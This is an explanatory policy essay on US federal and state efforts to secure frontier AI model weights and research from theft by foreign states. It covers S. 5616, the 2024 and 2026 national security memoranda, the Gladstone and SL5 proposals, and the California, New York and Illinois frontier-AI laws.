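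The bill's five findings concern terrorists and hostile states misusing AI, and none mentions espionage. One cites the September 2023 hearing at which Romney described his fright. King had signed the July letter asking OpenAI how it would prevent theft, yet the findings do not mention the breach behind that letter. The sponsors' announcement said the standards would protect models from "cyber breaches and intellectual property theft", but the written case for the security duty was thin, because the bill cites no incident or estimate to justify it.

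### Why the bill lapsed

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics' tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no action after the bill's introduction. The bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 15 days after it was introduced. Romney, who had not sought re-election, left the Senate at the same time.

The sponsors almost certainly did not expect a vote in two weeks over Christmas. Romney called the bill a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group's president, Brad Carson, called it a launchpad for the next Congress.

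The bill ran out of time, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators opposed it. But it would probably have faced strong opposition in 2025. The Republican platform had promised to overturn Biden's 2023 executive order, and Shaw (2025) noted in *The National Security Memo on AI* that conservatives particularly disliked that order's mandatory reporting by AI companies. S. 5616 would have required more mandatory reporting, backed by fines.

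### The memorandum's instructions

Biden signed his memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. It gave agencies more than 80 compulsory assignments, by Shaw's count, most of them about how the government should use AI and test it. The part on espionage is short. In it, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain the fruits of American AI work. It listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking as methods they had used before, and gave three main instructions:

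- Within 90 days, the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would review the government's intelligence priorities. They would recommend changes so that agencies got better at identifying foreign intelligence threats to the AI sector and to related industries such as chipmaking.
- Within 180 days, the director's office would identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. Agencies would then work continuously to reduce those risks.
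- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American businesses, would consider whether a deal gave foreigners access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or "critical technical artifacts". The memorandum defined these artifacts to include model weights and, in some cases, training data and code.

Unlike S. 5616, the third instruction covers investors, who may be able to learn a company's methods without breaking in.

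Officials described the memorandum's help for companies in stronger terms than its public text does. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the memorandum made threats to the AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority, which would bring more money and staff. He said it also directed officials to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) also made both claims.

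The memorandum's section on espionage orders only a review of priorities and states a policy of giving outside organisations "appropriate Government assistance" as necessary. It does not explicitly order agencies to pass intelligence to companies. Other sections tell several agencies to publish unclassified guidance on AI vulnerabilities and threats where appropriate, which would help companies but is very different from warning one of them about a particular spy. The classified annex may contain a stronger order. Agencies had to report to the president rather than the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much information companies received.

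### The case for a duty and the case for help

Sullivan argued that rivals had repeatedly used theft and espionage, and that the government already helped other industries defend themselves. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that American spending on frontier models, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, would be hard to justify if Chinese spies could steal the results for very little.

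CSIS illustrated the danger with a 2022 theft from the chip designer Nvidia, in which criminals took chip designs, source code and the passwords of more than 71,000 employees. This example supports a legal duty at least as well as it supports intelligence help, because stopping criminals requires only SL3, which a company can reach without secret information about foreign spies.

Supporters of the bill said little about theft, though ARI mentioned that it would make models more secure against foreign hackers. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* praised it as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI, and focused on weapons. The sponsors argued that the country could contain the dangers of AI without losing its lead, and under the bill, new requirements were not supposed to keep out new companies.

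A better argument for a duty starts from Aschenbrenner's point that a company may lose to its rivals if it alone slows down for security. A law that binds all of them can remove much of that disadvantage. Help from intelligence agencies does not remove it, because a company that receives a warning still has to decide whether to spend money and time responding.

An agency that helps companies can warn them as soon as it learns of an operation, whereas standards take months or years to write and can become outdated, especially if AI is making attackers faster. Companies have no other way to get some of this information. For example, a law could require careful screening of new employees, but only an intelligence service is likely to know that an applicant works for a foreign government.

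The two mechanisms would therefore have worked better together, and neither document ruled that out. Only the memorandum took effect. It didn't need Congress's approval, so Biden's successor could cancel it as easily as Biden had issued it.

### What survived the change of administration

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which Biden's officials had written the memorandum. He then ordered a review of the work that stemmed from it, according to FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin’s AI work*. The memorandum outlasted the order. The host of a Just Security podcast that year, *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, listed it among the Biden policies still in place. The 90-day deadline for the review of intelligence priorities fell two days after Trump's inauguration, though Shaw had expected the Biden White House to finish the review before leaving.

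Shaw also predicted that Trump would keep or expand the measures against foreign threats and drop those on bias, but warned that he might find it simpler to repeal everything and replace the parts he wanted. Trump did roughly the latter on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and all its associated guidance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gave two reasons, neither about protecting companies from spies: the old memorandum burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single suppliers.

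No part of the 2024 text remains in force, but one of its ideas does:

| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Trump's memorandum, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Review intelligence priorities to find threats to the US AI sector | No equivalent; it makes collection on threatening foreign AI technology a priority instead |
| List the ways foreign actors could compromise the AI supply chain | No equivalent list |
| Consider access to AI secrets when screening foreign investments | No equivalent instruction |
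| Help companies protect themselves, as a general policy | Partnerships with willing companies, with specific kinds of help |

The missing instructions may matter less than the table suggests. Agencies could have finished the first two tasks before June 2026 and kept using the results. The investment committee can still examine such deals, and the new memorandum called for its own classified annex.

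The help for companies became more concrete. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. These may include sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help vetting staff, and better physical and digital security at data centres. They also cover distillation, which the 2024 text did not name. Several of these measures address weaknesses Aschenbrenner had described, particularly the lack of background checks.

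The partnerships are still voluntary, and relations between a company and the government could affect how well they work. Under the same memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Breaking Defense interpreted the memorandum as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic, although the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model and the memorandum allowed a waiver for such cases. Agencies can also grant waivers of up to a year for sharing threat intelligence, and the partnership clause does not exclude Anthropic. But a company in a dispute with the Pentagon may be reluctant to let the government vet its staff or inspect its defences.

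## Proposals for a government-led project and for protection against the strongest states

Biden's and Trump's memoranda left frontier AI in private hands and offered the companies help. Others wanted the government to do much more, either by organising the development of AGI or by building defences that no company could build alone.

### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations, the first of which was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which they sent to Congress on 19 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed his memorandum.

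The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and said they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of this definition describes much more powerful systems than the first, so it's unclear what the project would have to achieve.

Under the commission's proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also direct the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system the Pentagon uses to get urgent goods. A manufacturer with a DX-rated order for electrical transformers, for example, has to fill it before its ordinary orders. The commission gave no specific funding plans, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

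These steps amount to a very large purchasing programme. The recommendation does not specify who would own the resulting models, and it contains no measure against theft, such as a required security level or checks on staff. Another of the commission's main recommendations would strengthen export controls, but those mostly restrict sales and do little to prevent theft. Officials could have added security terms to the contracts, but without them Congress would have been paying to speed up work that China might then steal.

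Congress had not funded such a project by mid-2026, though a House bill would require a study of a government-run AI system.

### Gladstone's investigation

In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, which examined how the US could protect such a project from China. They had spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They also toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it.

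The Harrises concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier company, and that the US should assume China knows all their algorithmic secrets. On this view the US has no lead to protect until it secures the companies, and faster American research may help China more than it helps the US. They described several kinds of weakness:

- **Software and access.** A former OpenAI researcher told them of two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them out undetected. He said managers knew of both but left them unaddressed for months.
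- **Buildings.** An attack costing less than $30,000 could close a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Sabotage can also lead to theft, because a company that loses its secure site may move the work somewhere less secure.
- **Suppliers.** Chinese manufacturers make many of the power and cooling components in American data centres, and for some parts there is no other supplier. A component could arrive with a hidden means of spying or sabotage.
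- **Leaking signals.** Computers give off electrical and other signals that reveal what they are doing. The Harrises watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the design of a small AI model purely from its hardware's power use.
- **Staff.** China's security services put pressure on people through relatives and property in China. A senior researcher said that well over half of the researchers at frontier companies were born abroad.

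Most of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and many passages are redacted in the published version. The former OpenAI researcher did not know whether the company had since fixed the flaws. Many of the other interviewees had spent their careers attacking facilities, so they were probably good at spotting weaknesses, but the existence of a weakness does not show that anyone has exploited it. The public cases that the Harrises cite, including phishing emails sent to OpenAI staff, are good evidence that China tries hard but much weaker evidence that it has succeeded everywhere. The Harrises also point to three techniques from the Chinese company DeepSeek that they say made its models more than ten times as efficient. This supports their claim that simple ideas can be worth billions of dollars, but it also shows that Chinese researchers can come up with such ideas themselves.

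Many of the Harrises' recommendations do not depend on a national project. Agencies would regularly send companies intelligence about threats, and the NSA would help every company strengthen its software. People with experience of sabotaging facilities would review data centre designs before construction. The government would fund small prototypes, perhaps of only eight chips, for testers to attack before anyone built a full site. The Harrises also wanted a faster private system of security clearances, backed by an executive order that would let companies hire and dismiss people based on the results.

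A full project would need a new data centre far from any city, because teams studying the question had tentatively concluded that no existing one could be made secure enough. The Energy Department would supervise the project, but private companies would run the research, since most specialists interviewed doubted that the government could manage such fast-moving work. The Harrises expected the project to cost significantly more than $300 billion a year. Investors would keep funding better models in return for profits from those that were safe to sell, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight.

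### A sprint to SL5

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 study, made a narrower proposal that the government spend two or three years developing the tools for SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nobody would have to use all the tools immediately. If a model proved strategically vital, its developer or the government could then protect it quickly. Without this preparation, protecting it would take years.

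Nevo gave two reasons why companies would not do this on their own. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw for use in a future war, for example, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, as Aschenbrenner had argued, a company that acts alone may lose to its rivals. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

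The White House would coordinate the effort. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. Other agencies would help chipmakers use anti-tampering technology, some of which the government has so far kept to itself. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, because commercial testers cannot imitate a state this closely.

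Companies could use many of these tools in their own buildings, but Nevo did not think private facilities would be enough. After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would support small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. These sites could also house a model in an emergency if it proved dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

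Nevo argued that creating this option does not by itself slow AI development. That seems right, but using the option would, and someone would have to decide to use it before a theft. He left open whether the law should eventually require companies to adopt the tools, the government should pay them to, or adoption should stay voluntary.

### The SL5 Standard of 2026

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group that Thiergart co-leads, has started to turn the goal into detailed requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI company decision-makers, data centre operators and chip providers among the group's participants. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to.

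The draft has 43 controls in ten families, such as personnel security and supply chains. It adds instructions to a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. The draft covers only measures that need years of preparation. Later versions are meant to add most of the remaining measures, taking them from existing rules for high-security government systems.

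Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models can do almost all of its AI research. They expect such models to be worth more inside the company than as products, which makes it realistic to keep them on a network with no outside connections. A public chatbot could not run on such a network, and in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody could extract its weights. The draft therefore offers little to a company that wants to sell its best model as soon as training ends.

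Within the isolated network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if every other defence fails. The draft sets no figure for the limit. At 100 kilobits per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about two and a half years to leave. The same limit would let out only around 2,000 words a second, the output of about 50 AI agents writing 40 words a second each. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only results and keeping the models' intermediate reasoning inside. Staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted drives, which may rule out training one model across several sites.

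The draft's rules for buildings borrow from those for rooms in which intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. Visitors enter through a small space between two interlocking doors. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Computers that hold the weights also sit in shielded racks that cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

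AI chips would have to block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt the data they send each other, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for some of this, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks.

**Staff.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a private version of the government's security clearance form, and those at the top two levels are also interviewed, as are their references. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, and those at the fifth accept restrictions on later jobs. Only people at the fifth level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they may not be there alone.

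A company can't add these protections quickly. Chipmakers have to include the security features before they send a final design to the factory, so a company must request them years before it buys the chips. A data centre can take more than a year to build, and adding shielding afterwards is difficult or impossible. The company also needs time to vet people and build a team that can monitor them. In October 2026, Anthropic was still only testing prototypes of isolated environments.

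Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a top intelligence service, and think companies may need government help or new legal powers. They also know of no reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has manipulated. Under their standard, a company's own security chief would certify its buildings, which is weak assurance when competitors are pressing the company to move faster. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, but according to the acknowledgements this does not imply endorsement. No law requires anyone to follow the standard.

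Federal work on the same problem is at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a draft written for NIST, which took comments until 25 September. The law firm Wiley writes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that agencies may later include the final guidance in their contracts. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, existing standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals. It also recommends starting from a proven baseline such as NIST's.

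### Objections to very high security

Security on this scale would slow research. Inside an enclave, nobody could write and run code interactively, because every program would need testing and a digital signature first. Thiergart and colleagues allow more freedom elsewhere on the isolated network, where AI-written experiments can run on confined machines without a full human review. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the full weights of the best model. That addresses the problem for most employees, but safety researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights and would face the strictest rules.

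Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much companies lose now. If they keep a share *s* of their advances secret and strict rules would raise this to *t*, the country has more secret advances with the rules than without them as long as they slow research by less than 1 − *s*/*t*. For an increase from 60% to 80%, the break-even slowdown is 25%. If companies now keep only 10% secret, as someone who believes the Harrises might guess, the break-even slowdown for reaching 80% is almost 88%. The case for extreme measures therefore depends heavily on the claim that China already has nearly everything, which outsiders cannot check.

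Strict vetting and isolation could also drive away leading researchers. AI Frontiers reported that, by some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and that it might be impossible to complete background checks on many of them. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Nevo replied that only small groups working directly with frontier models would face such isolation. The Harrises thought many researchers see their work as a calling and would tolerate the isolation. They also wanted to expand a programme that lets national laboratories give foreign scientists limited access.

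Nevo's answer works better for weights than for insights, because many more people have to know the insights. The Harrises also say that China targets people of Chinese ancestry, including some US citizens. Even if that is true, ancestry would be a crude and unfair test for spies. Companies would do better to ask people of every background about specific ties that a foreign government could exploit.

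Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. The Harrises heard from dozens of people in companies and government that some companies filter what officials learn and stop researchers from speaking to officials. They proposed whistleblower protections, a duty to report problems, and direct contact between overseers and technical staff. These would help officials with the right clearance, but not journalists or independent scientists. The Harrises' own report has the same problem, because readers can't judge some of its most serious claims without seeing the hidden passages.

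A project that succeeded could give very few people enormous power. The Harrises worried that an official appointed for four years might have more power than any leader in history, and that good security makes this worse by keeping the group small. They wanted several people to approve major decisions, and someone with the authority to stop development if security, control or oversight failed. The procedures for launching nuclear weapons could serve as a partial model. They didn't settle the main questions, including how many people must agree and who would check them, and they admitted that nobody has designed oversight for such a project. They also noted that a private company with superintelligence would pose the same danger. Nevo's sprint carries less of this risk because several companies could use its tools, although the government would own the most secure sites.

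A national project could also make competition with China more dangerous. Its electricity use would be impossible to hide, and the Harrises expected China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. They still wanted the US to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the outset, and accepted that the contest could escalate, potentially to nuclear war. They argued that private companies are already provoking China by trying to build superintelligence, and that the technology to verify an agreement was years away, so the US could not yet trust one.

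The first reply is reasonable, but it doesn't justify sabotage. The operators interviewed insisted that defence fails without offence, but people who have spent their careers on offence may overrate it. Neither Nevo's programme nor the SL5 Standard involves attacking foreign AI projects, so a government could adopt either without risking the escalation such attacks could cause.

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even purely defensive security could make a race worse. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the rest, so each would have a strong reason to hurry. Each improvement in security moves the world slightly closer to the second case.

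The post points out a problem with this argument: investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI even though governments could probably steal its models. A likely explanation is that a company can earn a lot from customers before and after a theft, and that a thief still needs chips to run the model at scale. Better security would then add only a little to the incentive to invest. Better security could also make it easier to slow down, because a leader that expects its work to leak can't pause for safety without losing its lead. The post sets misuse aside, but concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

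## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

State legislators came closer than Congress to requiring a particular level of security from frontier developers. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required companies to defend their models against sophisticated attackers, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require the largest companies to describe their security practices and follow them.

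### The security duty in SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, two months before Romney and his colleagues published their framework. The legislature passed it in late August. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and some expensive modified versions of them.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to "implement reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before it started training a model. The protections would have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker who combines methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception to get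 into an organisation and stay there. State intelligence agencies are the clearest examples.

The duty began before training, so it would have protected a model that a company used only for its own research. S. 5616 might not have covered such a model. The duty did not cover algorithmic insights.

Other provisions would have supported this duty. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement for the state attorney general. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any theft of model weights that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

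If a violation led to injury, theft of property or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. A court could also have awarded damages.

### Arguments over the duty

*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this clause the bill's biggest flaw. The post argued that nobody can keep a patient and dedicated adversary out of a network, because software and people can both be exploited. It said a company would be held responsible for a break-in that began at one of its suppliers, while the security vendor whose product failed would avoid responsibility through the terms of its contract. An attacker could also exploit the required auditor, the post said, because staff would readily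 open an email attachment from their auditor.

Commenters replied that the bill penalised companies for lacking appropriate protections, not for being hacked, and theirs is the better reading. The post also quoted an earlier version of the clause without the word "reasonable", which made the duty look stricter than it was in the final bill.

The critic was still right that a company could not easily know in advance what counted as reasonable protection against a state. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. Under the bill, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its safety and security protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If all the leading companies had been at SL3, each would have had a decent defence. The duty might have brought the weakest companies up to the industry's usual level without pushing any company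 to the level needed against a foreign intelligence service.

Most of the public argument was about other parts of the bill. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because they were concerned about innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups as opponents.

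### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

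Newsom did not mention the security duty, and his objections are weak arguments against it, though they are stronger against the bill's rules on testing and release. Expensive models are the most worth stealing, so a cost threshold is a sensible way to decide which developers must guard against spies. The setting where a developer uses its model also matters little once someone has stolen it, because the thief can use it for anything.

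Newsom rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, and thought a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act. After the veto he convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener wrote a new bill, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

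### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

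The law does not define "unreleased". It probably means weights that the company has not published, which would include those of a commercial chatbot. On a narrower reading, it covers only models that nobody outside the company can use yet, so a company would not have to say how it protects its most popular product. This law, too, omits algorithmic insights.

SB 1047 would have required companies to have reasonable protections, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe their protections and follow that description. Suppose one company promises that two people must approve every access to its weights and that its network will cap outgoing data, but then lets the cap lapse for a month. Another company promises only "commercially appropriate safeguards" and maintains SL2 security throughout. The first company has violated SB 53 and the second probably hasn't, even though the first was harder to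 steal from the whole time.

This gives companies a reason to promise little. They can also weaken a promise later if they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. They may redact details to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Lohn's complaint that the state provisions are generic and abstract seems fair.

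Requiring companies to describe their security practices still has some advantages. Companies can update those practices as attackers improve, without waiting for a legislature or a court to revise a standard. Customers, investors and reporters can compare the published frameworks, and a company that makes a materially false statement about following its own can face a penalty. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, on New York's similar law, suggests that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show publicly that they have considered the risks. That approach works better for risks that outsiders can test, such as how a chatbot responds to dangerous requests, than for the security of a company's servers, which only an insider or an attacker is likely to discover.

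### When a theft becomes reportable

SB 53 narrowed the reporting duty much more than the duty to protect weights. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A theft could also lead to a reportable incident if someone used the stolen model to cause a catastrophe, such as an autonomous cyberattack that did more than $1 billion of damage.

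Companies have a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only when the risk comes from a critical safety incident. On a literal reading, a company that has just lost a dangerous model therefore doesn't have to warn anyone until the model has hurt someone.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or follow its framework, lies about the framework, or fails to report an incident.

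SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The law probably would not have helped Aschenbrenner with his memo about OpenAI's security. He would have had to show that assessing or managing such risks was part of his job, and the law may not protect disclosures to board members. Poor security is also not a violation if it complies with a vague framework, so an employee would have to argue that it created a catastrophic danger.

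### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers would amend it. The version she signed was closer to SB 1047. It required companies to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that this included a compromise or release of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The reports would have gone to the state attorney general and the homeland security division, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

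New York Governor Kathy Hochul thought the RAISE Act bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her signing memo promised published frameworks with standardised criteria (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

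The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's clause on unreleased weights word for word and its requirement of death or bodily injury. The wording became more specific, as Hochul wanted, but officials lost the right to hear about most thefts. A few differences from California remain:

- Companies must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how they "approach" it. This could support a case against a very vague framework.
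- The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours from when the company determines that one has happened or has good reason to believe so. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.
- The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- A privately held developer has to tell the office who owns 5% or more of it, and who has done so in the past five years. That could alert officials to a foreign investor with unusual access, although the lawmakers' findings do not mention espionage.

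The office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It might use this power to ask companies about thefts that have not injured anyone, but a company could argue that the legislature deliberately excluded such thefts.

### Illinois and the outside audit

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it into law on 6 July. At the signing, Pritzker said the alternative was to let a handful of actors evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people, Capitol News Illinois reported.

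The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same security clause and injury requirement as the other two laws. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The maximum penalties match New York's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies don't need a framework under it until 2028.

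Illinois added an annual audit, also starting in 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company, and gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor's report covers whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, any material deviations and the quality of its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

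An auditor could therefore discover that a company had stopped following its own rules on access to weights, even if no theft had occurred. This is the most useful security provision in the three laws. However, the auditor checks only whether a company follows its framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. To address the worry that auditors give attackers a way in, the act lets a company require them to work on its premises and bar them from copying documents or taking notes.

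The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

### One theft under four texts

Suppose that in March 2028 a foreign intelligence service bribes an administrator at a large frontier developer that operates in all three states. The administrator copies the weights of a model trained with $200 million worth of computing. The company finds out a week later. It had promised in its framework that two people would approve every access, but managers had waived this rule for one team to save time. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

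| | Report due now | Report due if the theft leads to an injury | Maximum penalty for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attorney general, within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Already due | $20 million, plus possible damages |
| California, SB 53 | None | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million |
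| Illinois, SB 315 | None | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | $1 million |

Under SB 1047, the company would probably have had to report the theft. It might have argued that an intelligence service was unlikely to use the model for mass killing, but that would have been hard to defend for a model with strong hacking abilities. The attorney general could then have asked whether a system that let one administrator copy everything was reasonable protection against a sophisticated attacker.

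Under all three enacted laws, the company has broken its framework and could owe about $3 million in total if every attorney general sued over that one violation. If it had never promised the two-person rule, it would probably owe nothing. The company doesn't have to tell the attorneys general about the theft, but they might learn of it from an employee, or from the Illinois audit if the auditor noticed that the rule was off.

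Even an injury might not lead to a report, because the company would need to learn of it and connect it to the stolen model. An intelligence service that quietly used the model to improve its own AI or break into foreign networks would leave little evidence of any connection. The reporting rules are therefore weakest for the kind of theft that worried Aschenbrenner and the Harrises. None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to report its 2023 breach, because the hacker took discussions rather than weights.

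The original RAISE Act would have treated a theft much as SB 1047 did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a congressional draft released in June 2026 also drops the requirement of actual harm, but it would override state laws on model development for three years.

### Enforcement and the order against state laws

Only California's law was in force by December 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge. The state's attorney general can impose a penalty only by suing, which would normally be public, but it is unclear whether the office has investigated anyone. The Office of Emergency Services keeps incident reports confidential. Its first anonymised summary of them is due in January 2027, as is the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports. Few thefts qualify as reportable incidents, so a summary that listed none would be poor evidence that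 nobody had stolen any weights. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's a year later.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied the law's text closely, including its narrow definition of a reportable theft.

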